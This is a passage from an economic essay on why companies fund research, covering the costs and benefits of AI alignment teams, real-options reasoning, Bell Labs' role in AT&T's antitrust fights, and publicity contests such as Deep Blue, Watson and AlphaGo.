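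*Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that many of the company's recruits joined because of "some responsible or positive practice". He asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, hoping those companies will adopt the practice too. If they do, Anthropic loses its hiring advantage, but each company still has a reason to keep the practice, because one that dropped it would have to pay more for the same people.

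A trusted alignment team could save a company much more than the publishing discount alone if it let the company pay all its employees less. Suppose the company has 5,000 employees who cost an average of $500,000 a year each, or $2.5 billion in total. Paying them 1% less would save $25 million a year, as much as the full publishing discount on the example team. Paying them 8% less would save $200 million, enough to cover the team's entire cost.

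It is hard to say whether the true figure is nearer 8% or zero. 钟 reports a figure from the data firm SignalFire that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as Anthropic's were to move to OpenAI. But Anthropic's shares were also rising quickly, and the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million when the company went public in November 2026. We therefore can't tell from these moves whether people joined for the mission or the money.

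Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Candidates can rehearse an answer, and some pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. A low salary would be a more reliable test, because only people who value the mission would accept it, but Anthropic's shares have made the job attractive even to people who don't care about the mission.

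A sacrifice by employees also does not always save the company money. Ivan Vendrov, a former Anthropic employee, recalls in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) that the recruiter asked whether he would pledge to donate two thirds of his equity. Such a pledge may show commitment, but Anthropic grants the same number of shares whether the employee keeps or donates them.

Commitment to a mission can also lead people to leave. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and left the industry. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger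 put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. But he stayed at the company, which he thought was trying its best.

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so his case suggests that concern about safety affects retention outside alignment teams too. One resignation cannot show how common this is. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), based partly on interviews with former employees, reports that most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community. The company has since grown to more than 5,000 people and has at times struggled to keep its original culture. More than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Anthropic says it remains true to its founding vision.

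Managers would have a strong reason not to cut alignment research if most of the company's staff would quit or demand more money in response. That protection weakens as the company hires people who join for reasons other than alignment research. It also depends on employees noticing the cuts, and while they would notice if the company closed the team or barred it from publishing, they might not if it gradually moved researchers from long-term work to product work.

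Sudden wealth could make freedom more important to employees. Those with $40 million no longer need the salary, so they may stay only if they like the work. In *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To an Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo raises the possibility that many will leave. But that wealth came from investors who expected very large profits. A company that had promised only a normal return would have few employees rich enough to ignore their pay.

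### If AI does more of the research

AI systems already carry out some alignment experiments, and a company does not have to pay them more to keep the results secret. As they do more of the work, a company will spend less of its research budget on people and more on computing, so a discount on pay will save it less. If the example team kept its $200 million budget but had only 25 researchers at $1 million each, a 25% discount would save just over $6 million, about 3% of the total.

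The remaining researchers might cost much more. In its summary of the study *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, Anthropic hopes that experts will still make those calls as AI does more of the hands-on work. If the 25 people who make them for the example team cost $3 million each, the same discount would save nearly $19 million. They would probably be among the ablest researchers in the field, the group that wanted the most extra pay to give up publishing in Sauermann and Roach's surveys. A company might then need far fewer researchers but allow publication to get a few it could not otherwise hire.

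## What is it worth to keep a research option open?

Some research can benefit a company every year through learning and cheaper hiring. Other research benefits it only if circumstances change, and a company may fund that research to be ready for the change. This is the options motive, *O* in the decision rule.

A financial option gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. If the share is worth less than that price, the holder lets the option lapse and loses only what it cost. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Dixit and Pindyck drew on the theory of financial options to explain how companies invest. With a "real option", a company spends a little now for the chance to make a larger investment later if the news is good.

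### Why uncertainty raises the value

Suppose a company can spend $10 million on research now and decide in three years whether to spend another $100 million turning the result into a product. The value of the option is

*average of max(V − K, 0) − cost of the research*

where *V* is what the product turns out to be worth and *K* is the $100 million. The "max" is there because the company builds nothing if *V* is less than *K*. In each row below, the two possible values of the product are equally likely:

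| Possible values of the product | Average value | Average gain from being able to choose | Gain after paying for the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 million or $110 million | $100 million | $5 million | −$5 million |
| $50 million or $150 million | $100 million | $25 million | $15 million |
| Nothing or $200 million | $100 million | $50 million | $40 million |

A company that had to commit to both stages at the start would lose $10 million on average in every row. If it can stop after the first stage, it gains more as the range of outcomes widens, because the good outcome improves while the loss from the bad one stays at $10 million.

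However, uncertainty does not always favour starting now. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, separated what a company can learn only by doing the work from what it will learn anyway. In one of his examples, scaled up to millions, a finished project will be worth $2.8 million. The first phase costs $1 million and has an even chance of completing the project. Otherwise, the company needs a second phase costing $4 million. The expected cost is $3 million, so the project seems to lose $200,000. But the company can give up if it needs the second phase, so starting is worth −1 + 0.5 × 2.8 = $0.4 million.

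In his other example, the project is worth $3.2 million and costs $3 million today, but next year the cost will be $2 million or $4 million, with equal chances. Investing now gains $200,000. Waiting, and investing only if the cost falls, gains 0.5 × ($3.2 million − $2 million) = $600,000 on average.

Crouzet and Eberly (2026), in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, use Pindyck's model to explain why American companies cut research less than other investment in recessions. In private-sector data since 1950, spending on equipment and buildings has a correlation of 0.73 with the business cycle, against 0.45 for R&D. A drug company learns nothing about whether a drug works by postponing the trial, so greater uncertainty can be a reason to go ahead. If the company can learn only by investing, and ignoring interest, it should start whenever

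*expected cost < (1 + σ²/2) × value of the finished project*

where *σ* (sigma) measures the uncertainty about cost. With *σ* at 0.4, a typical value in their illustrations, a project worth $100 million justifies an expected cost of up to $108 million. That is a modest allowance, and other explanations could account for the pattern in the data.

Alignment research involves both kinds of uncertainty. Only experiments will show whether a method for supervising more capable models works, which is a reason to start. But even without an alignment team, a company will find out whether customers and regulators insist on better-aligned models, which is a reason to wait unless it would then be too late to build a team.

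### Do companies treat research this way?

McGrath and Nerkar (2004), in *Real Options Reasoning and a New Look at the R&D Investment Strategies*, looked for evidence of options reasoning in the patents of 31 large drug companies from 1979 to 1995. A company's first patent in an unfamiliar field might be luck, so they treated a second as a sign that the company had deliberately taken an option there. Companies followed 4,013 of 7,654 first patents with a second in the same field. They were more likely to do this if the first patent had broad uses or the field had many competitors, and less likely if they had already entered many other new fields.

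Options theory predicts this pattern, but so does the simpler explanation that companies with limited budgets pursue whatever looks most promising. McGrath and Nerkar also point out that, unlike the holder of a financial option, a company has to keep spending to keep a research option open. If it stops investing in a field, it stops learning about that field, which in effect ends the option.

### Breadth and surprises

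Nelson's argument that broad companies gain more from basic research is partly about options. If each business in a company has an independent 5% chance of finding a use for an unexpected result, a company with ten businesses has about a 40% chance of using it (1 − 0.95¹⁰), compared with 5% for a company with one.

In Akcigit and colleagues' French data, each additional industry in which a firm operated was associated with a 3 percentage point increase in its ratio of basic to applied research spending, about half the average ratio for a single-industry firm. Jovanovic (1993) also found signs that research on one product helps with others in the same firm, and Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2015), in *Killing the Golden Goose*, found that American companies published less as they narrowed. But in Rotemberg and Saloner's model in *Benefits of Narrow Business Strategies*, the disadvantage of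 breadth is that a company may choose badly among its employees' ideas, which matters because employees are rewarded only for ideas the company adopts.

An AI company with a single general-purpose model may have a broader business than it appears to, because its customers use the model for everything from programming to legal work. A method that made the model more reliable could be valuable in all of these uses. But its chances of helping in each use are not independent, since a method that doesn't work on the model won't help in any of them.

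### Xerox PARC and the Transformer

Xerox, which made its money from photocopiers, opened the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970. Gary Starkweather, a researcher there, built a laser printer by adapting a copier, and Xerox began selling a commercial version in 1977. Laser printers earned the company billions of dollars, far more than the laboratory cost.

PARC also developed the graphical interface, which lets people use a computer by pointing at windows and icons. Xerox tried to sell it in the Star workstation, which cost more than $16,000 in 1981. Three years later, Apple's Macintosh brought a similar interface to the public for $2,495. According to Arora and colleagues, Apple and Microsoft were the main companies to profit. Xerox's direct return from Apple was small. In 1979, it had let Apple's engineers see PARC's work as part of a deal to buy $1 million of Apple shares.

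The difference fits Nelson's argument. Xerox already had the factories, sales staff and customers for a machine that printed pages, but it would have had to build a personal computer business almost from nothing. The research gave Xerox the option to make that larger investment, but the company made it poorly. One success as large as the laser printer also doesn't show that such laboratories usually earn back what they cost. PARC is famous partly because it was unusual, and Arora and colleagues write that corporate research often failed to deliver returns to shareholders.

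In June 2017, eight Google researchers published the Transformer, a neural network design they had tested mainly on translation. Rivals could read the paper as soon as it came out. OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model the next year (the T stands for Transformer) and for ChatGPT in November 2022. All eight researchers eventually left Google.

Google still gained a lot from the work. It used Transformers to improve its search engine from 2019. Because it already had large language models and people who understood them, it could also release a rival chatbot to the public less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. We can't tell how much more Google would have earned by keeping the design secret, since it would also have lost the improvements that outsiders made. The case shows that a company can publish a result, lose much of the benefit to rivals and still have the expertise to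 respond quickly.

### What the example team's option is worth

The example team costs $600 million over three years. Suppose there is a 10% chance that alignment then becomes the limit on sales, perhaps because customers won't trust more capable models with important work until someone can show they are reliable. Suppose also that a company that is ready would gain $10 billion. The expected gain is $1 billion, so the option is worth $400 million more than it costs. If rivals use the published research to take half of the gain, the company loses $100 million on average. It breaks even if it keeps 60%.

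Money that arrives later is worth less, because investors could earn a return on it elsewhere. The table assumes a normal return of 10% a year, with the team paid at the end of each year until the gain arrives:

| When the gain arrives | Company keeps all of it | Company keeps half |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 years, no discounting | +$400 million | −$100 million |
| After 3 years | +$254 million | −$122 million |
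| After 4 years | +$49 million | −$292 million |
| After 5 years | −$137 million | −$448 million |

Even if the company captures the whole gain, the option isn't worth its cost if the gain takes five years to arrive, mostly because the company has to keep the team in the meantime. If it could dismiss everyone after three years and keep their expertise, the option would be worth its cost for a wait of up to about seven years.

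These sums assume that the company spends the full amount whatever it learns. Suppose instead that it decides whether to continue after a year, based on the team's work and outside events. Half the time it learns that alignment will not limit sales, and it closes the team. Otherwise the chance rises to 20%, and it continues. The expected cost falls from $600 million to $400 million, while the expected gain is unchanged. A company that keeps only half of the gain now comes out $100 million ahead, or $36 million after discounting. But this result depends on the company being willing to close the team, so a team funded as an option is not guaranteed to last.

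A smaller team might also be enough. The 24 specialists the company might employ to follow outside research would cost $144 million over three years. Suppose they gave it half the full team's chance of being ready. If the company keeps half of the gain, they would bring in $250 million before discounting. The other 76 researchers would add another $250 million but cost $456 million, so the options motive would support funding only the 24 specialists.

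### If rivals hold the same option

In *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow list two conditions for option value. The investment must create future choices, and it must give the investor a chance at better access to the results than others have. A published alignment method creates choices for everyone, including companies that paid nothing for it.

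However, a paper leaves out much of what its authors know, such as which experiments failed and how to make the method work on the company's own models. A company whose staff did the research can therefore act sooner than its rivals. It can also choose research problems that increase this advantage. McGrath argued in *A real options logic for initiating technology positioning investments* (1997) that firms can make an option more valuable by investing to change what limits it, ideally in ways specific to the firm. For an AI company, that favours tools built around its own training methods over general theory. The research that best protects the option may therefore be less useful to researchers elsewhere.

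### An argument that can defend anything

Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, object that most research has no natural point when the option expires. A failed experiment shows only that one approach did not work with a given amount of time and money. The project's supporters can always propose another approach or use, and a longer life makes the option look more valuable on paper. When the company tries to stop the project, the managers running it negotiate over what counts as failure. Adner and Levinthal also note that option value fits the language of corporate finance better than older reasons for exploring, such as having resources to spare. Managers could therefore use it to justify what is really spending from spare profits.

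Long-horizon alignment research is especially open to this objection. If the expected problem has not appeared, the team can say that models are not yet capable enough, and it may be right. A company could set a limit in advance, for instance by ending a line of work if its methods do not carry over from small models to the company's largest one within two years. Adner and Levinthal favour firm limits of this kind but admit that they may lead a company to throw away discoveries it was not looking for. Du Pont, for example, would have missed nylon if it had held Carothers to a fixed goal.

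McGrath and colleagues reply that a company should revise its rules for stopping a project as it learns, and that it can shrink or redirect the project instead of ending it. The advice is reasonable, but it gives managers back the discretion that worried Adner and Levinthal. A company without spare profits would need someone outside the team to decide whether new evidence justified a change of plan.

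### Hiring or buying the skill later

A company could save the $600 million and wait, hiring specialists or buying a company that employs them only if alignment became a problem. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had paid about $2.7 billion in a deal with the start-up Character.AI, largely to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's eight authors. That price is high, but a company that waited would pay it only if the problem arose. Suppose the expertise would cost $3 billion and the company would keep all of the gain. Again ignoring discounting, waiting to buy is worth 10% of the remaining $7 billion, or $700 million, while keeping the team is worth only $400 million.

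This comparison assumes that the new team would be useful at once. It might need months to get started and run its experiments, and meanwhile the company could not sell to customers who wanted proof of reliability. If the delay cost the company more than $3 billion of the $10 billion gain, keeping a team would be the better choice. Rivals would probably also want the same specialists then, which would raise the cost of hiring them, and some might refuse to join a company that had shown no earlier interest in their work.

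The value of keeping expertise therefore depends heavily on how long it would take to catch up without it. Expertise is worth keeping if the need could arise within weeks, for example after a serious accident or a sudden change in what models can do. With a year or two of warning, a company could wait and still be ready in time. AI systems that take over more of the experiments would shorten the time needed to catch up, but only for a company that still had people able to judge the results.

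## How did Bell Labs help defend a telephone monopoly?

Research can also protect a company's monopoly, because a government that wants to break it up may hold back for fear of losing the company's laboratory. This is part of the reputation motive (*R* in the decision rule), and the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) relied on it for decades. AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, provided most of the telephone service in the United States. Researchers at their laboratory, Bell Labs, invented the transistor in 1947.

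### How telephone customers paid for research

AT&T owned most of the country's local telephone companies, the main long-distance network and Western Electric, which made the equipment. Western Electric paid Bell Labs to design specific products. The local companies paid for research through a "license contract" with AT&T, which also covered advice and other services.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 90362* (1979) describes the terms of the license contract between AT&T and its local companies. Until October 1974, each local company paid AT&T 1% of its revenue. After that, it paid a share of AT&T's actual costs, plus a return on the capital involved. Pacific Telephone, the subsidiary that served California, paid $12 million in 1965 and $69 million in 1977. About 40% of license contract spending went to Bell Labs.

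State regulators set local telephone rates so that a company could recover its reasonable costs and earn a fair return on its capital. Suppose a telephone company has costs of $4 billion a year and needs another $800 million to give investors that return. The regulator lets it collect $4.8 billion from customers. If the company then spends $100 million on research, and the regulator accepts the expense, it may collect $4.9 billion. Its profit stays the same, and its customers cannot avoid the charge because they have no other telephone company to switch to.

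Bell Labs is therefore a less clear example of spending from spare profits than it seems. AT&T needed market power to pass the cost of research on to its customers, but in principle it could have done so while earning only a normal return. In a comment printed in Noll (2003), *Report of Workshop on Basic Research in Telecommunication*, the mathematician Rob Calderbank said he thought the guaranteed return had even encouraged open-ended research, since AT&T earned more by investing more. That would be true of laboratory buildings and equipment, which counted as capital, but for expenses such as salaries AT&T could only recover what it spent.

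Bell Labs grew along with the telephone system:

| Year | Bell Labs staff | Bell System revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 6,000 | $3.2 billion |
| 1955 | 10,000 | $5.3 billion |
| 1960 | 12,000 | $7.3 billion |
| 1965 | 15,000 | $11 billion |
| 1982 | more than 25,000 | about $70 billion (1983) |

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) gives the figures up to 1965, taken from Peter Temin and Louis Galambos's history of the company. The number of staff in 1982 comes from a 1983 article, *Bell Labs Won't Have to Share Ideas as Much*, and the 1983 revenue comes from American Heritage. Most of the staff worked on development. According to Noll's report, research at its peak, before the 1984 break-up, had 1,200 researchers and cost about $300 million a year, less than half a percent of the Bell System's revenue.

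### The antitrust suit of 1949

In January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T for monopolizing telephone equipment. It wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. According to History of Computer Communications, Western Electric would have had to sell its half of Bell Labs to AT&T, which already owned the other half. The department did not want to close the laboratory, but under its plan the laboratory would have lost its close connection with the factories that made what it designed.

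Four months later, the same government, through its Atomic Energy Commission, asked AT&T to have Bell Labs run Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Truman (1949) wrote to AT&T's president that this was a chance to provide "an exceptional service in the national interest", and AT&T took on the work. Bell Labs had contributed to about a thousand military projects during the Second World War, including radar, so the government was now suing a company on which its armed forces depended.

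Watzinger and colleagues, relying mainly on a 1959 congressional report, describe how AT&T used this. In 1952, with the Defense Department's support, the company got the case paused because of the Korean War. After Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, AT&T lobbied the government to drop the case, arguing that the Bell System was too important to national defense to break up. The attorney general, Herbert Brownell, invited the company to suggest concessions that would cause it "no real injury", and AT&T offered to license its patents. Meanwhile, the defense secretary told Brownell that separating Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation".

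The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept. AT&T kept Western Electric. In return, it had to license its existing patents free of charge and later ones at reasonable royalties, and it had to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

It is hard to say how much the defense argument contributed to this result. The congressional report called the decree "devoid of merit" and blamed the Defense Department's lobbying and Brownell's lack of will. But Stanley Barnes, one of the officials involved, said that confining AT&T to a regulated business had seemed enough to control it. Investors evidently liked how the case was going. In early 1954, around the time Brownell met the company's managers, AT&T's shares rose to about 11% above the level predicted from other large companies' performance.

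### What AT&T gave away

The decree opened up 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all American patents then in force. Watzinger and colleagues measured how other inventors used them. For each Bell patent published before 1949, they looked for other companies' patents from the same year and technology class with the same number of citations so far. They matched 4,533 Bell patents to 70,180 others.

Other companies cited the two groups equally often until 1954. They then began to cite the Bell patents more, and the gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. Between 1955 and 1960, citations to Bell patents were 17% higher than they would otherwise have been. Most of the increase came from young, small companies and individual inventors, whose citations rose by 32%, compared with 6% for everyone else. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had licensing agreements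 with AT&T and gained nothing from the decree, did not cite the patents more. This makes it less likely that citations rose because Bell's fields had become more popular.

The increase came entirely from outside telecommunications. The journal version of the study (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues 2020) confirms this pattern. The local telephone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric, so a rival with free access to Bell's patents had few customers to sell to. AT&T therefore gave up little that mattered to its own business. About 58% of the patents had their main use in other industries, which the decree barred AT&T from anyway.

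AT&T had already licensed the transistor to other manufacturers on generous terms, charging $25,000. *Mother of Invention*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology* of Jon Gertner's history of Bell Labs, attributes this generosity to AT&T's sensitive political position, which led managers to present the company as a public resource. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later said that the 1949 suit allowed an independent American semiconductor industry to get started.

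### Why the argument failed in 1982

By the 1970s, other companies wanted to connect their own equipment and long-distance lines to the Bell network. They complained that AT&T was shutting them out, and in 1974 the Justice Department sued again. According to History of Computer Communications, AT&T's strategy was to contest the legality of the suit, delay it and ask Congress for help.

Online Archive of California's *Guide to the United States of America v. American Telephone & Telegraph* lists the organization of Bell Labs and the importance of private innovation among the main themes of the trial record. The expert witnesses included Charles Townes and Arthur Schawlow, two of the physicists behind the laser, and Nathan Rosenberg, the economist who asked why firms do basic research. AT&T's defense also used economic theory associated with Bell Labs and Princeton University, according to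 *Divestiture and Deregulation in Telecommunications*.

The company made a similar case to state regulators. In California, the regulator's staff argued that basic and applied research mainly helped Western Electric develop products, so telephone customers should not pay for it. They would have left only $64 million of Bell Labs' $218 million annual spending on research and early development in the license contract. Morris Tanenbaum, a Bell System witness, replied that if the local companies stopped paying, much of the work "would probably not be done".

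However, AT&T's competitors used the same research as an argument against the company. They showed that over two years, payments under the license contract had provided about $7 million for one project on business telephone systems, mainly a switchboard that Western Electric sold in competition with theirs. The competitors had to recover such costs through their own prices, while AT&T could pass its costs on to every telephone user. The commission decided that research helped the network and Western Electric's products about equally, and let Pacific Telephone include only half of its basic and applied research costs in its rates. The commission had no power to stop the payments, so the other half fell on Pacific Telephone's shareholders, chiefly AT&T, which owned about 90% of the company.

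The Defense Department again wanted to spare AT&T. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that the department and the Reagan administration pressed William Baxter, the official in charge of the suit, to settle. Baxter refused because he believed regulation itself gave AT&T a reason to exclude competitors. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, and the break-up took effect two years later.

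Because AT&T kept Western Electric and most of Bell Labs, the government could break up the monopoly without separating the laboratory from the factories. This made the research argument against a breakup weaker than it had been in 1949. But the breakup did separate the laboratory from the local customers who had paid for much of its research.

### Research after the break-up

Noll (1987), in *Bell system R&D activities*, found no major change in the laboratory's staff or funding after the Bell System was broken up, though he worried that competition would make AT&T more secretive and its funding less stable. The National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) includes figures he gathered later. The Bell System had about 1,200 researchers in 1981, and the companies that came out of it had 1,920 in 1997 and 1,570 in 2001. Total R&D spending rose from $3.2 billion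 in 1981 to $6 billion in 2001. If those figures are not adjusted for inflation, real spending hardly changed, since consumer prices nearly doubled in that time.

The kind of research changed more than the amount. Most participants in Noll's 2003 workshop thought that researchers were working on shorter-term problems and had less freedom to choose them. Many participants had led or worked in these laboratories and wanted the government to fund more research, so they had a reason to stress the decline. But later events support them. Bell Labs had passed to the equipment maker Lucent when AT&T split a second time, and its research budget fell from about $350 million in the mid-1990s to about $115 million in the early 2000s, during a telecommunications slump. By 2008 only a few scientists there still did basic physics, according to Physics Today's *The bell tolls for Bell Labs* (2008). Dick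 Slusher, who spent 41 years at the laboratory, recalled that the standard for the first 30 was "Do good physics", and that managers then wanted to know whether the work could help the company.

The break-up was one cause among several, and it removed the main protection against the others. The local companies no longer paid the fee. They set up a joint laboratory, Bellcore, but later sold it, and by 2003 they were doing no basic research, according to Noll's workshop report. AT&T now had to compete for long-distance customers, and its rivals could benefit from its research without paying. In *The future of AT&T Bell Labs and telecommunications research*, Noll (1991) thought it was no longer fair for AT&T to pay most of the industry's research bill. The economist Roger Noll reported that in 1987 federal regulators also proposed limiting AT&T's prices instead of its rate of return. Under a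 price limit, a company keeps the savings if it cuts research but cannot raise its prices to pay for more.

The break-up did not reduce innovation in the industry as a whole. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared technologies in which Bell had been active with similar ones in which it had not. After the break-up, American inventors filed 19% more telecommunications patents, or about 1,065 extra a year. The former Bell companies filed 24% fewer than expected, or about 107 fewer a year, but their number of important inventions did not fall. Patents are a poor measure of basic research, so Tanenbaum may have been right that some of it would disappear, but the break-up harmed American innovation less than AT&T's supporters had feared.

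### Was protection the reason for the research?

AT&T had technical reasons to do research long before the government tried to break it up. Calls could not cross the country until engineers found a way to amplify the signal along the line. According to the National Research Council, this took years of fundamental work on the vacuum tube, beginning in the 1910s. The license contract included research starting in 1918, and Bell Labs opened in 1925.

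Managers were also willing to stop research that had no use in telephony. Karl Jansky traced radio static to the stars while at Bell Labs, but management barred him from pursuing this because it was outside the laboratory's field, according to Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*. A company that did science mainly for prestige would probably have let him continue.

Rate regulation explains why the money was steady. AT&T reported spending a stable share of its revenue on R&D from 1949 to 1960. If it had funded research to protect itself, it should have spent more while the 1949 suit was pending and less afterwards. Bell Labs' staff did grow more slowly than the Bell System's revenue in later years. Both grew by about two thirds between 1950 and 1955, but over the next ten years staff grew by half while revenue doubled. This might mean that AT&T felt safer, but rising pay could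 also explain it. AT&T also kept funding research after it had given away its patents, as one would expect if customers were paying.

The government was reluctant to act against AT&T's monopoly because of the company's defense work, but military contracts paid for most of that work separately. The Defense Department needed engineers who could design radar and factories that could build it. It would have had much less reason to defend AT&T for its basic physics research alone.

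AT&T may have had more than one motive for funding research. *Theodore N. Vail and the role of innovation* (Galambos, 1992) treats innovation and control of the political environment as parts of one strategy, which AT&T's president Theodore Vail pursued from 1907. Still, the evidence suggests that politics affected how AT&T shared its research more than how much research it did. The company licensed the transistor cheaply and offered up its patents while it was under political threat. Once the threat had passed and it faced real competition, it had more reason to keep its results to itself.

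### When research buys political cover

Research can protect a company if a government can take away something valuable from it, believes that doing so would end the research, and cannot get the research elsewhere. These conditions roughly held in the 1950s, at least for military work. But in 1982 the government could expect most of Bell Labs to survive the break-up.

Even then, the protection has to be worth its cost:

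*(fall in the chance of the loss) × (size of the loss) ≥ (research cost that the company bears)*

AT&T earned $5.75 billion in 1983. Suppose a break-up would have cost it a tenth of that, or $575 million a year. If AT&T had paid the full $300 million a year for research, the research would have been worth the money as protection only if it lowered the chance of a break-up by at least 52 percentage points. If customers had covered all but $50 million, a fall of 9 points would have been enough.

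AI companies have no captive customers to pay for alignment research, but they may have more to lose. If new restrictions would cost a company $5 billion a year, the example team's $200 million budget would pay for itself by making those restrictions 4 percentage points less likely.

Today's AI companies meet the condition only in part. Governments can restrict what they sell, and some have begun to pass AI safety laws. But several competing companies do alignment research, as do universities and non-profits, so a government could act against one company without ending the research. Some experiments can be run only on a company's unreleased models, which gives that company a stronger claim to protection. A government could instead require the company to give outside researchers access to those models, much as the 1956 decree gave other inventors access to AT&T's patents.

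A government that wanted to protect an AI company would probably value its most capable models more than its alignment research, just as the Defense Department valued AT&T's engineers and factories. The company might then be safe from regulators whether or not it kept its alignment team. The team would protect the company better if officials mainly feared that the models were dangerous and relied on the team's published work to judge them.

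## What does a company gain from a famous research demonstration?

Bell Labs helped AT&T win political support over decades. A company can also try to build a reputation in a week by having a machine compete against a human champion or by solving a famous problem in public. This also falls under the reputation motive, *R* in the decision rule, but it works mostly as marketing. The company hopes that people who admire the result will buy its ordinary products.

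### Why buyers pay attention to a contest

Few buyers can judge a computer system before they use it, but anyone can see who won a chess match. A win is informative if outsiders can confirm it, if it takes an ability that buyers also need, and if a company with weak technology would probably have lost.

Suppose buyers think a supplier is equally likely to be strong or weak at the work they want done, and a strong supplier has a 60% chance of winning the contest. Their opinion after a win depends on how often a weak supplier would also have won:

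| Weak supplier's chance of winning | Chance that a winner is strong |
|---|---|
| 5% | 92% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 60% | 50% |

In the last row, buyers learn nothing from the win, perhaps because the contest was too easy or tested something unrelated to their work. The company can still profit from the publicity until buyers find this out.

### Deep Blue

IBM hired two computer scientists in 1989 to build a chess machine, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. The machine lost 4–2 to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and beat him 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. *Deep Blue victory still a milestone 10 years later* (Alterio, 2007) put the cost to IBM at about $5 million.

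The best-known estimate comes from IBM itself. Schaeffer and Plaat's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* quotes the company as saying that the 1996 chess match, which it lost, brought more than $250 million of "free favorable advertising". Such estimates usually value news coverage at the price of the same amount of advertising space, and IBM would never have spent $250 million advertising a chess match. But if the coverage was worth even a tenth of that to IBM, it was worth five times what the machine cost.

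The claims about IBM's share price are weaker. Schaeffer and Plaat report that the shares rose by more than $4 after Deep Blue won the second game. IBM had about 500 million shares, so the company's value rose by some $2 billion. But the shares cost roughly $165 each, so the rise was only about 2.5%. The Dow Jones average gained about 2% on the next trading day, and the remaining half a percent is well within an ordinary day's movement.

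EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* also credits the match with a boom in supercomputer sales. IBM's history doesn't mention one, although it lists financial modelling and drug development among the later uses of the technology. Customers could buy the type of computer Deep Blue ran on, but Deep Blue also needed 512 special chess chips, which would have been useless for financial modelling.

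Kasparov suggested that human players had helped IBM's machine in the second game. Outsiders could check the moves but not how the machine had chosen them, so IBM's victory came with an accusation of cheating. Schaeffer and Plaat thought the disputed move had an ordinary explanation, since the machine had spent about 15 minutes on it instead of the usual three.

IBM then retired Deep Blue and gave the team other work. By 2007, a home version of software that had beaten a later world champion cost $137.50, according to Alterio.

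### Watson

IBM's next big contest was *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz. In February 2011 its Watson system beat the show's two most successful players. A team that grew to around 25 researchers had worked on Watson for about four years. IBM gave the $1 million prize to charity.

This time IBM tried to sell the winning system, Watson. It set up Watson Health in 2015 and spent about $4 billion buying companies that held medical data. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a Watson system to advise cancer doctors, but shelved it without using it on patients. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. IBM sold most of Watson Health's assets in 2022, reportedly for a little over $1 billion.

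*Jeopardy!* questions have short answers that the producers know in advance, and most of those answers appear in reference works. A cancer doctor has to work from incomplete notes, and specialists may disagree about the right treatment. Watson's win was strong evidence that IBM could build a quiz machine, but as evidence about hospital work it belonged in the last row of the table. The win may have misled IBM's managers as well as its customers. If so, the demonstration cost IBM most through the business plan that followed, since the research itself had cost far less than $4 billion.

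### AlphaGo

Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. DeepMind estimated that more than 200 million people watched. Google has not published the cost, but the version DeepMind described in January 2016 could run on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips.

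Google had no Go product to sell, so its gains were indirect. Two months after the match, it revealed that AlphaGo had played on chips it had designed, which it later rented to cloud customers. DeepMind also turned from games to the protein research for which John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize. The match may have helped DeepMind recruit the people who did that research, although that benefit belongs in *H*.

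None of this shows that AlphaGo earned back its cost. In 2018 DeepMind lost £470 million on revenue of £103 million, which came from other companies in Google's parent group, Alphabet. Google's search advertising could easily cover such losses, so spare profits explain AlphaGo about as well as marketing does. The match also alerted competitors. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called it China's "Sputnik moment", and the Chinese government published a national plan for AI the following year.

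### Theorems in place of champions

Machines now beat people at every well-known board game, and AI companies have moved on to famous unsolved problems. People who cannot follow the solution to such a problem can still tell from decades of failed attempts that it is hard, and it helps if they understand the question. When OpenAI (2026) announced in May that a model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, it described the problem as "easy to state and remarkably difficult to resolve".

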